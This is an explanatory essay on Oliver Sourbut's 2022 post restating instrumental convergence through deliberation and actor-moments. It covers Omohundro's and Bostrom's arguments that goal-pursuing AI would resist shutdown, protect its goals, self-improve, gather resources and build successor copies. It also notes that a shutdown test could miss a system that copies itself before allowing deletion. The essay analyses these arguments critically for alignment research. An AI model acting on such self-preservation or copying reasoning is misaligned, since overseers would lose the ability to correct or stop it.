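# Oliver Sourbut's "Deliberation, Reactions, and Control" and its restatement of instrumental convergence

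## The post and the ideas it starts from

"Deliberation, Reactions, and Control: Tentative Definitions and a Restatement of Instrumental Convergence" is an essay by Oliver Sourbut, who has a professional background in machine learning. He posted it on 27 June 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Sourbut asks what happens inside a system that searches, plans or acts on purpose, including animals, plants, bureaucracies and natural selection as well as software. He answers that such a system proposes possible courses of action, promotes some of them over others, and acts on the outcome. He then uses this account to re-derive instrumental convergence, the thesis that a wide range of final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. For example, a program for proving theorems and a program for selling shoes both need electricity,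 and both need to avoid being deleted to achieve much.

### A sequence on goal-directed behaviour

The essay is the third of four posts in Sourbut's sequence *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*. It follows an introduction, published on 16 June 2022, and a short post on decision-makers that are part of the world they act on. The fourth post, *Deliberation Everywhere*, collects examples. In that post, Sourbut left more sophisticated systems to later instalments and promised to discuss where deliberation comes from, but the sequence's contents list includes neither. This gap matters for the argument about convergence, because the argument is mostly of interest for systems that can plan well ahead, and Sourbut worked out his definitions mainly on simpler ones.

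The sequence starts from a complaint about the vocabulary of wanting and having goals. In *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, Sourbut (2022) observes that people deal mostly with other people, whose minds work much alike, so this vocabulary lumps together things that could be separate. Two behaviours may look identical in their usual surroundings but differ elsewhere, and two features may occur together so regularly that an observer who sees one assumes the other. Attributing a human mind to an ant or a company works well enough in its usual environment, so people have little reason to stop. The entomologists, AI researchers and business executives who know better seldom talk to each other.

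An organism can do something that looks deliberate without weighing any alternatives, because the slow process that produced the organism has already done the searching and left it with a reflex. In the organism's habitat, the reflex gives the same result as real deliberation. In a new setting it may not, so an observer who wants to predict what the organism will do there has to know whether it is deliberating or acting on reflex.

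Richard Kennaway, a reader of the introduction, gave a simpler account. He defined goal-directed behaviour as an entity observing the world and varying its actions to bring those observations to certain values, which are its goal. This is a workable definition from the outside, but it fits a thermostat and a ship's navigator equally well, and Sourbut is interested in the kind of difference that separates them.

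Because of the same worry about language, Sourbut tries to avoid the word "agent" and writes "actor" and "controller" instead. He considers "agent" a perfect example of the confusion because it has so many connotations. He thinks the word partly caused the muddled reception of the Gato paper, DeepMind's 2022 report on a single neural network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm.

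Sourbut opens the essay by calling the analysis speculative and adds that "to some extent it feels vacuous", though he thinks it is valuable for further research and communication. He has no privileged view of the "source code" of the animals and institutions he describes, so his decomposition may not match what they actually compute. He also says little about how to find out what a system's goals are. This omission matters because instrumental convergence is a claim about systems that have goals, and the essay gives little help to a reader who doubts that a particular system has any.

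### Outside the world and inside it

The usual model of a decision-maker separates it from its environment and treats it as lasting through time. The decision-maker receives observations, computes, perhaps updates its memory, and acts. Its action changes the environment, which produces a new observation, and the loop repeats. This is the Cartesian picture, named after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances.

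Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate it with a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards, and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at each later step. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

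Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no fixed channels for input and output. She is smaller than her world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so she can examine and alter herself. Embedded agency is the study of decision-makers in Emmy's position.

Even the word "choose" is hard to define for Emmy. Alexei can compare what the game would return for each button, but Emmy takes only one action, and which one she takes is a fact about her world that she might work out beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a program that must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The program searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five yields more, and otherwise takes the ten. Given enough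 time to search, it takes the five. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic: if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". A proof of this would make the program take the five. The claim about the ten would then be trivially true, because an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So a proof would make the whole statement true, and by Löb's theorem the program can find one.

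Sourbut explicitly ignores the questions of what counts as an act and how to reason about acts a system does not take. He takes two ideas from embedded agency. The first is that any real decision-maker can do only so much computing in a given time, so it cannot know every fact or even every consequence of the facts it has. The second is that the boundary between actor and world needs to hold only for the duration of a single action.

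### One action each

*You Only Get One Shot*, the second piece in Sourbut's sequence, is about the idea of a single action. Sourbut proposes treating the actor-moment as more basic than the lasting agent. An actor-moment is a decision-maker considered only for the span of one action. It has one opportunity to act, and then it is part of the world's history. How long a moment lasts depends on the algorithm, and Sourbut does not try to set a specific length.

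From there he moves in short steps from memory to the creation of successors. He states the steps abstractly, but a program that schedules trains can illustrate them. Every action changes the world, and the program is part of the world, so every action changes the program, if only slightly. Suppose the program records that a bridge is closed. This changes one compartment, its memory, and leaves the rest as it was. Engineers call this a state update, but the program has still changed itself. If it instead rewrote the rule it uses to rank timetables, everyone would call that self-modification, though the only difference is which part changed. A state update is therefore self-modification confined to a compartment set aside for it.

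The program could instead start a different program on another machine and then shut down. Its action would again determine what makes decisions about trains tomorrow. Sourbut calls this successor engineering, and self-modification is the case in which the successor occupies the same place as its maker. An action may also leave behind nothing that resembles the actor, in which case the deciding stops.

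Demski and Garrabrant had come close to this in their account of robust delegation, the problem of creating or becoming a successor that reliably pursues one's own goal. The maker has all the power in the sense that it decides what successor to make, but the successor has it in the sense that it is much more intelligent. They note that the problem arises when an agent learns over time, makes a large improvement to itself, or merely builds a powerful tool. This is unsurprising in terms of actor-moments, because each case involves an action that shapes what acts next.

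Sourbut calls the stance an intuition pump, to be used with caution, and grants that the Cartesian picture is approximately true of most actors people meet. He explains this by natural selection, which has favoured creatures that hold together and keep their goals. He suggests that artificial systems may have easier access to other ways of influencing later actor-moments. He offers no evidence for this, but the stance does not depend on it. The stance treats an actor's persistence as one possible effect of an action instead of assuming it.

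One reader objected that this sounded more like an intuition pump for myopia (concern only for immediate results) than for embedded agency, but then partly withdrew the objection, noting that a chess program can settle on a single move and still look far ahead. Sourbut conceded that "one shot" was perhaps a poor phrase, since he had meant a single action, and in machine learning it often refers to a single training example. He replied that a typical chess program is myopic about episodes, at least in the sense that its training rewards only what happens within one game. It is not myopic about actions, because the training aims to maximise the total reward over the game rather than the reward for the next move. A myopic actor-moment would at minimum have to be indifferent to whether similar actor-moments exist in the future.

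The reply seems right. How long something exists doesn't determine how far ahead its concerns reach. A person signing a will acts once and may care about the next fifty years. But an actor-moment that was indifferent to what came after it would have no reason to preserve anything, so an argument for convergent goals has to assume actor-moments that are not myopic.

### The same means for different ends

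The thesis that Sourbut restates has two standard sources. The earlier is *The Basic AI Drives* by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, illustrates the argument with a chess-playing robot. A better algorithm would help the robot in every future game, so it has strong reason to improve itself. A botched change that altered its goal would do harm for just as long, so it also has reason to understand itself, state its goal explicitly and protect that statement. It will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess.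 Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will gather them, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts.

Omohundro did not expect prohibitions on self-modification to hold. He argued that a system designed with a kind of revulsion against changing its own code might build proxy agents to run the computations it could not run itself. His argument approaches Sourbut's chain from the other direction, since a system that cannot modify itself can get much the same effect by making a successor.

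The later source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that some instrumental values would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, although filing one serves nearly everything else they might want. He does not say how wide a "wide range" is, and the later power-seeking theorems are an attempt to replace the phrase with mathematics.

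Bostrom lists five such goals. The first is self-preservation. If an agent's goal extends into the future, in many scenarios the agent can help advance it by staying around, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. The second is goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent has a reason to do this because it is more likely to serve its present goals later if it still has them. This doesn't apply to subgoals, which a sensible agent revises all the time.

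Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions here. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that others will trust its promises or believe its threats of retaliation. Omohundro credits the case of threats to Carl Shulman. An agent might also discard part of its goal because storing that part uses more resources than it is worth, or it might have a goal about which goals it has. Omohundro regards most such cases as odd. Bostrom lists more exceptions and observes that people often seem content to let their values drift.

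The third is cognitive enhancement, which helps an agent make better decisions. The two accounts differ most here. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to approach the economists' ideal of rationality, in which an agent maximises expected utility. Such an agent avoids circular preferences, like those of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so travels in circles without ending up better off. Competition removes only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but a system that inspects its own design can also remove the rest, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom replies that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and saves the effort of fixing them. He adds that intelligence doesn't always justify the resources it uses. The sea squirt larva, for example,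 swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. Bostrom's view is more convincing, at least for systems with limited computing power, which are the only kind Sourbut considers.

The fourth goal, technological perfection, means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values, provided the benefit exceeds the effort of developing and learning the new technique. The fifth, resource acquisition, follows for much the same reason, since both resources and technology help with physical projects. Even an agent with a modest goal could keep acquiring resources. If it only wanted to make 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, so long as it had nothing better to do with them. But for an agent that can't expand easily, or whose rivals have already taken the available resources,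 acquiring more may not be worth the effort.

Bostrom comes very close to Sourbut's starting point in one remark about software agents. Such agents can copy themselves and change bodies, so the survival of a particular body or program need not matter much to them. Bostrom suggests that in a population of such agents it might be better to distinguish individuals by their final values, which would make continuity of goals a key part of survival. But his argument for self-preservation concerns an agent that will still exist later to achieve its goal, and an actor-moment does not last that long. Any reason it has to shape the future must concern later decision-makers with similar goals, and Sourbut treats self-preservation and goal-content integrity as two ways to ensure that such decision-makers exist.

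## Deliberation, reaction and control defined and tested

Sourbut defines a deliberation as any part of a decision algorithm that combines three functions within one actor-moment. He gives each function a type, which specifies its inputs and outputs.

- Propose: S → Δ{X} (nonempty). From its current state S, the system generates a collection of candidate proposals X, with at least one member. The symbol Δ means that chance may play a part, so the same state can yield different candidates on different occasions.
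- Promote: S → {X} → {V}. Given the state and the collection, the system attaches a weight V to every proposal.
- Act: {X × V} → A. The system takes the proposals, each paired with its weight, and turns them into activity A in the world.

Sourbut illustrates this with a drawing of a robot that has two ideas, delivering an ice cream and delivering a grenade. The robot promotes the first idea, demotes the second, and hands over the ice cream.

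The types leave a lot open. A proposal must correspond to an action in some way but need not be an action itself. The weight is usually a number, though Sourbut mentions a committee in which it matters who voted for each option as well as how many did. A system may score its proposals one by one, or sort them by comparison without scoring them. Some systems combine two of the functions.

The robot picks one proposal and carries it out, and Sourbut calls such systems optive. He calls systems promotive if they keep many proposals and only shift weight between them. His standard example is natural selection, which makes some of a population's many gene variants more common and others rarer, but seldom leaves just one. He regards the difference as one of degree, since choosing one proposal amounts to giving all the others a weight of zero. He also suspects that sophisticated deliberators are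 often promotive. If so, an observer may not find a moment when such a system chose a single proposal.

### Reaction, control and recursive deliberation

A reaction is a deliberation with exactly one candidate proposal, so Promote has no effect and the three functions reduce to one. A thermostat reacts, because it adjusts the heating without generating alternatives. Proper deliberation needs more than one candidate. A parliament voting on a motion has at least two, passing it or rejecting it. The debate promotes and demotes them, the vote picks one, and some organ of the state carries it out. A debate that changes minds and produces a new draft is closer to promotive deliberation.

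Sourbut defines control as repeated deliberation by a system whose actions leave its algorithm essentially intact. The thermostat and the parliament both qualify, because they remain intact after acting and go on to act again. Iron that rusts reacts but controls nothing, because rusting uses up the iron. A catalyst comes through the reaction unchanged, so it has the beginnings of control. One reader objected that the word "control" evokes classical control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. Sourbut agreed, and said that this was partly why he chose it, since those devices are a subset of his controllers.

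In control, each action leads to one later deliberator of much the same kind, while recursive deliberation allows any number of later deliberators, which may be of different kinds. A gene that replicates, for example, produces several copies of itself. A person crossing a room delegates, because the intention to cross shapes where the feet go, and that shapes what the muscles do. Replication usually involves delegation too, because genes build the cells and bodies that do most of the spreading.

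A deliberator's boundaries need not match those of an organism. When an ant colony forages, the paths that individual workers take are the proposals, and chemical trails promote the paths that lead to good food. The colony deliberates this way without any single ant having to weigh the options. Market arbitrage, by contrast, is a reaction even if every trader deliberates carefully. Traders buy a good where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which pushes the two prices together.

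### Good proposals and good evaluation

Gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks. At each step it computes which small change to the network's parameters would reduce the network's error fastest, and makes that change. It is a reaction because it makes one proposal and acts on it. Natural selection deliberates properly, since it tries out many variants at once and promotes the fitter ones. In *Deliberation Everywhere*, Sourbut observes that the two produce similar results under the right conditions, but that natural selection uses far more resources to do so.

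Sourbut's explanation is that gradient descent has a very good rule for generating its one proposal, while natural selection relies on random mutation and so wastes most of its attempts. He concludes that good proposals matter at least as much as good evaluation, and he thinks most discussions overemphasise evaluation. The example supports this less clearly than it seems to, because a gradient comes from the error function, so the proposal already contains information about which changes would score well. One could equally say that gradient descent has excellent evaluation built into Propose. The comparison still shows that a system can do well without weighing alternatives.

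Moss and climbing plants make a better comparison, because both spread up trees and search the same two or three dimensions. Moss spreads more or less at random. A climbing plant's tendril is biased upwards, tends not to double back on itself, and grows towards light, and it gets results much faster. Sourbut attributes this speed to better proposals about where to grow, because it is less clear that climbing plants are better than moss at judging the places they reach. Foraging ants are faster still because they can smell food from a distance, although they also save resources by laying a chemical trail instead of growing a stem. Sourbut gives no measurements for these comparisons.

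Suppose the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the system picks the best of n proposals. The expected quality of its choice is μ + σm, where m is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m is 0 for one draw, about 1.5 for 10, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. This fits Sourbut's remark that a good enough evaluator can gain a few standard deviations, with rapidly diminishing returns.

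A generator whose typical proposal is one standard deviation better than another's therefore does about as well with 10 attempts as the other does with 100. A reaction can match the best of 1,000 proposals if its only proposal is 3.2 standard deviations better than average. If the evaluator's scores are also normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the expected result falls to μ + ρσm. At ρ = 0.5, choosing from 100 proposals gains 1.25 standard deviations, which is less than a perfect evaluator gains from 10. When a few proposals are vastly better than the rest, as may happen in research, the normal distribution understates the benefit of trying many, so the model overstates the relative advantage of a good generator.

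Sourbut returned to this split in a 2025 essay on exploration in AI, which asks why some researchers are better than others at choosing experiments. He divides their "taste" into coming up with promising proposals and telling good ones from bad, and compares these to the skills of a chef and a food critic. He adds that researchers may also be able to refine a proposal, which in the 2022 scheme would be a further round of proposing. Taste comes mostly from experience in a particular field. Someone who has never worked with a material has no instinct for which experiments on it would be informative, and would still need to run some however fast they reasoned.

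### Where the line falls

Sourbut admits that once reactions count as a kind of deliberation, the definition covers practically everything. Even a rock qualifies, because it has one candidate action, which is whatever a rock would do. He replies that the scheme is useful for telling proper deliberators from reactions, and for asking where a given reaction came from and what deliberation it approximates. This is reasonable, but it makes the scheme depend almost entirely on whether a system has one candidate or several, which can be surprisingly hard to settle.

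A neural network trained to drive a car might only be able to turn left, turn right or go straight. It then gives each option a score and the software selects one, so Sourbut counts it as a very basic proper deliberator. If the network can instead turn the wheel to any angle, it typically produces a single angle directly, and he counts it as a learned reaction. Replacing that continuous range with 200 fixed wheel positions would therefore change the network from a reaction to a deliberator under his definitions, even though the car might drive almost exactly as before.

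Continuous movement doesn't rule out proper deliberation, however. *PlanDiv* (2026) describes a robot controller that computes several internal plans from its current situation and ranks them before committing to one. The controller counts as deliberating because it constructs alternatives, whatever form its final action takes.

Gradient descent is also hard to classify, because each step is a reaction but something has to decide whether to take another. Sourbut describes an outer process with two standing proposals, "step again" and "stop", which it judges by a measure such as the remaining computing budget. The training run as a whole therefore deliberates weakly and delegates most of its work to a reaction. He also wonders whether smooth chemical reactions might consist of countless tiny deliberations. The best reason to count "pass" and "reject" as two proposals for a parliament, but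 not "on" and "off" for a thermostat, is that the parliament represents both options and does something to compare them, while the thermostat goes straight from a temperature to a setting.

Sourbut accepts that matching an algorithm to a real system involves some arbitrary choices. He defends the practice by arguing that nobody with limited computing power can reason without abstractions, and that good abstractions predict well. For example, an observer who describes an ant colony as a search for food can predict what will happen if someone puts down food in a new place or moves some of the ants. Both this description and the description "ant" would immediately fail on the surface of the sun.

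This reply doesn't make the line between reaction and deliberation sharp, but it does provide a way to look for it. If a system weighs A against B, suppressing A should tend to make it do B. If an experimenter can find A and B inside the system and get that result, the distinction is a feature of the system. For the car with 200 wheel positions, both descriptions may predict the same driving, and then the choice between them matters little.

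Richard Kennaway's rival definition, from his comment on Sourbut's introduction, avoids the problem because it requires only that a system steer its observations towards set values. One can test this by disturbing the system and watching whether the observations return to those values. The test excludes the rock, which Sourbut's definition includes, but it doesn't distinguish a reaction from a proper deliberation.

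### Have AI systems learned to deliberate?

In 2022 many AI systems deliberated because programmers had written that structure into them, and this is still common. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reproduces the prompts for Tree of Thoughts, a technique that comes close to a literal version of Propose and Promote. One prompt is for generating exactly three candidates for the next few actions, and another is for scoring each candidate from 0 to 10. Even an ordinary language model selects each word from a fixed vocabulary, which makes it a deliberator in the same weak sense as the car with three options. Sourbut thought it unclear whether training alone had ever produced a system that generates and weighs alternatives of its own.

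In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, as it wrote rhyming couplets. One couplet began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model started the second line, features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) were already active for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The model ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected a planned word they had chosen into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

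This is good evidence for Propose and Act, since there were two candidates and altering one changed the whole line. The evidence for Promote is weaker, because one word may have been more active than the other without any comparison of the lines each would lead to. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

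Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied a stricter test to the Qwen-3 family of open models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. An internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word and to write a context that suits it. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", it had to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and suppressing its "accountant" features made it do worse.

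When writing couplets, the larger Qwen models prepared a rhyme in advance. But when Hanna and Ameisen steered a model towards a new rhyme, the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own earlier choices, may create more pressure to plan. Newer and larger models may well do better. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s NLAs Reveal Claude Planned Rhymes During Couplet Completion* reports that Anthropic used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found Claude Opus 4.6 considering possible rhymes ahead of time.

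In Sourbut's scheme, a model can plan ahead without deliberating. A model that writes "an" to prepare for "accountant" has planned ahead, but it is still reacting if "accountant" was its only candidate.

The best evidence of learned deliberation comes from a much smaller system. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the level unsolvable with one bad push. The network's designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no search procedure. Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. These requirements are very nearly Propose, Promote and Act.

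The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity which way it would next move onto each square and which way it would next push a box off that square. Together these predictions formed a map of the network's plan, which showed routes growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes it also showed a short route that the network then dropped for a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

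Then they altered the plans directly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's internal activity so that it represented the long route. Depending on which layer they altered, the network walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples.

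The answer to Sourbut's question seems to be yes. The network's design dates from 2019, so some systems had probably learned to deliberate before he asked. A determined sceptic could still say that the network holds one plan at a time and keeps revising it, which would make its planning a rapid series of reactions. That objection depends on how long a "moment" lasts, which Sourbut lets vary with the algorithm. If a moment is the time between one move and the next, a network that tries two routes before moving has deliberated.

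### Weighing alternatives in writing

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This text often looks like deliberation. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found much more variety and conflict between perspectives in two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, than in ordinary language models. But the text is deliberation in Sourbut's sense only if the weighing in it affects the outcome.

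Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Theater* by giving multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at any point in its reasoning, and compared them with a second language model that could read only the text so far. On easier questions, which mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before it could be predicted from the text. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe immediately measured its confidence at over 90%. The model then went through all four options three times, with no change in its measured confidence.

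On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the reader improved together as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the models were working out the answer as they wrote. So the same model can deliberate on a hard question even if it only appears to deliberate on an easy one. Changes of mind also seem mostly genuine. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easier questions, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were about twice as common per step when the model had not been highly confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between the exact moment of a written change of mind and a shift in the model's internal prediction.

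In a related experiment, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes read a model's decision about whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine, from its activity before it had written any reasoning. Pushing that activity in the other direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model then often justified the new decision in its written reasoning. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a trained model playing noughts and crosses wrote out a sensible plan, including how its opponent would have to respond, and made the best possible move, but it misdescribed the board in the same passage. The model probably didn't use its written analysis to choose the move.

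None of this shows that a model deliberates towards the same end from one occasion to the next. That was the main disagreement in *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a December 2023 dialogue between Sourbut and the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Both accepted that language models do some planning without writing it down. Turner thought of this planning as one of many routines that a model uses when they are useful, and saw almost no evidence that models use it to pursue the same goal across situations. Sourbut largely agreed about the models of the time. He pictured general planning machinery that takes its goal from the context, and thought that further training, or software that keeps giving a model the same instructions, might make the goal more stable.

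The distinction matters for instrumental convergence. A model that plans towards a rhyme in one conversation and a tool call in the next has learned to deliberate, but it may have no lasting goal that depends on what comes after it.

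## The restated argument, premise by premise

Sourbut's argument for convergence begins with a single actor-moment that has a goal. It has four steps.

1. A deliberator is one actor-moment, with limited abilities and knowledge.
2. Its goal is one that a single round of deliberation cannot reliably achieve, or one that it could achieve more fully by refining its actions later.
3. So, other things equal, it can expect more success from actions that bring about and empower later actor-moments with a similar orientation.
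4. If it does well by bringing about such successors, then, other things equal, it does even better by bringing about better ones.

A successor can be better in the same ways as any deliberator, such as by having better proposals or more computing power. For example, a surveyor who can't finish mapping a long coast today can look after her health so that she can continue tomorrow. She can also write down her measurements, train an assistant or buy a faster boat. On Sourbut's account, all of these improve later rounds of the same project.

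Bostrom's five goals fit into this scheme as follows. The first two come from step 3 and the other three from step 4.

| Goal | In Sourbut's terms | The surveyor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Later actor-moments exist to continue the work | Staying healthy |
| Goal-content integrity | They still aim at the same thing | Not losing interest in the map |
| Cognitive enhancement | They remember more, propose and evaluate better, or compute more | Keeping notes, studying geometry |
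| Technological perfection | They act more effectively | A faster boat |
| Resource acquisition | There is material to turn into more or better copies and delegates | Money to hire assistants |

Survival has no special place in this scheme. If the surveyor fell ill, her assistant could still finish the map. Bostrom allowed for this only with software that can copy itself, but Sourbut treats it as the general case. Demski and Garrabrant likewise see no deep difference between keeping one's own goals stable and building a successor that shares them.

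A program that lets someone delete it may seem indifferent to the future, but if it has already started a copy elsewhere, it has acted in line with step 3. A test that checks only whether a system resists shutdown would miss the copying.

Sourbut still finds it useful to distinguish self-preservation from goal-content integrity when a system stores its goal separately from its abilities. For example, a delivery robot that keeps its destination in a settings file can remain undamaged while someone changes the destination.

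### A worked example

Sourbut gives no numbers for the argument, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose each proposal has a 0.05 chance of achieving the goal, and the deliberator tries four proposals per round and always recognises a success. The chance of success in one round is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If each round leaves a similar successor, the chance of success within five rounds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64.2%. This increase is the benefit in step 3.

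If the deliberator makes no attempts in the first of the five rounds and instead doubles the number of proposals it can try in each later round, it tries 32 proposals over the other four rounds, and its chance of success rises to 80.6%. This increase is the benefit in step 4. With only two rounds, the improvement makes no difference, because the deliberator tries eight proposals either way. With one round, it doesn't help, because no rounds are left for trying proposals.

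The improvement might also damage the goal. If a successor that has lost the goal always fails, the probability of success is 80.6% times the probability that the goal survives. This is better than 64.2% only if the goal's probability of surviving is above about 80%.

| Rounds in all | Try every round | Improve first, then try | Goal must survive with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 0% | Never worthwhile |
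| 2 | 33.7% | 33.7% | Never worthwhile |
| 5 | 64.2% | 80.6% | 80% |
| 10 | 87.1% | 97.5% | 89% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 99.96% | 98% |

With 20 rounds, the deliberator will very probably succeed anyway, so it should accept almost no risk to its goal. Self-improvement is most attractive when there is enough time to benefit from it but not enough to make success likely without it.

Making a copy can be safer than changing oneself. Suppose the deliberator spends the first of five rounds creating a copy to work beside it, and a copy that loses the goal merely stops helping. This also doubles the number of proposals, but if the copy loses the goal, the original can still try 16 proposals and succeed 56.0% of the time. The copy is therefore worth making if it has more than about a 33% chance of keeping the goal.

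### Goals that end soon

Step 2 excludes from the argument any goal that one action completes, along with the goals of myopic actor-moments. Bostrom borrows a stranger case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. He might be excellent at finding means to his ends and still do nothing on Monday to avoid agony on Tuesday.

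Step 2 excludes fewer goals than it seems to, because a deliberator with limited knowledge can rarely be certain it has succeeded. Someone who has posted a letter may gain a little by checking that it arrived. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips is an extreme case. But the gain can be tiny. If each proposal in the worked example had a 0.99 chance of success, a round of four would fail only once in 100 million rounds, and even a trivial downside would outweigh the benefit of another round. So step 2 is true of a great many goals, but for some of them the reason to act is very weak.

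### What "other things equal" leaves out

An actor-moment has only one action, so if it uses that action to build a successor, it may be unable to use it on the goal directly. Persisting often requires no such tradeoff, since the surveyor doesn't stop existing when she takes a measurement, but copying or improving oneself usually does. Sourbut acknowledges that the size of such improvements matters, but doesn't try to quantify it.

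In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin shows why the drawbacks can't be left for later. Bostrom's argument needs the claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal, and Sharadin asks what it means to promote a goal. One answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. By that definition doing nothing can never promote a goal, but it does promote the goal of a job applicant who will get the job if he keeps quiet and lose it if he does anything else.

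Another answer is that an action promotes a goal if doing it makes the goal more likely than not doing it. Suppose writing to either the head of department or the dean would get the applicant the job, and he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head then makes no difference to his chances, so it wouldn't count as promoting his goal, even though it guarantees him the job. Sharadin instead compares two actions, so that doing A rather than B promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given A than given B. He argues that this undermines Bostrom's claim about acquiring extreme amounts of resources.

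In the two-round example, improving promotes the goal compared with idling, but not compared with trying. The condition "other things equal" limits the comparison to actions that differ only in the successors they produce, and real deliberators seldom face such a choice. Sourbut's argument therefore identifies a benefit but doesn't establish whether it outweighs the disadvantages.

Self-preservation may hinder some of a deliberator's other goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that it can help with one goal without helping with an agent's final goals as a whole. For example, a program might have two goals, finishing a calculation and obeying its operator. If the operator tells it to shut down, staying on would help with the first goal and defeat the second. Sourbut could reply that a deliberator's "orientation" includes all of its goals. But then an observer would need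 to know a good deal about those goals before predicting that it will try to survive, and the convergence thesis was attractive because it seemed to make this unnecessary.

### Two undefined terms

Sourbut doesn't define "empowerment". If it means becoming better able to achieve the goal in question, step 3 is nearly true by definition. If it means gaining generally useful things, such as money or technology, step 3 is more informative but has exceptions. Bostrom gives the example of handloom weavers, who may have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms. The looms made textile production more efficient, but the weavers expected them to make their skills obsolete. Whether a technology empowers someone depends on who else gets it and what they do with it.

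"Similarly oriented" is harder to define. For step 3 to work, the successor has to aim at the same outcome as its maker, whether or not it resembles its maker. Running the same algorithm isn't enough. An egoist who wants only his own pleasure could make a perfect copy of himself, but the copy would want only its own pleasure, and the two might then compete for the same resources.

But many useful successors don't aim at the same outcome either. Sourbut counts a robot's motors as delegates, and a motor that holds an arm at a set angle isn't oriented towards delivering ice cream. It is useful because the robot chooses the angle. So step 3 leaves out the large class of helpers with narrow goals that fit into a larger plan.

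Such helpers can also be dangerous. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent that only tries to make money. The sub-agent may suggest plans that appear to just make money but would destroy the world to make more of it. A motor is safe because it can do so little, but a delegate with a narrow goal is riskier when it is more capable, so a similar orientation matters more as the delegate's abilities increase. Adding this dependence on ability is probably the best way to repair step 3.

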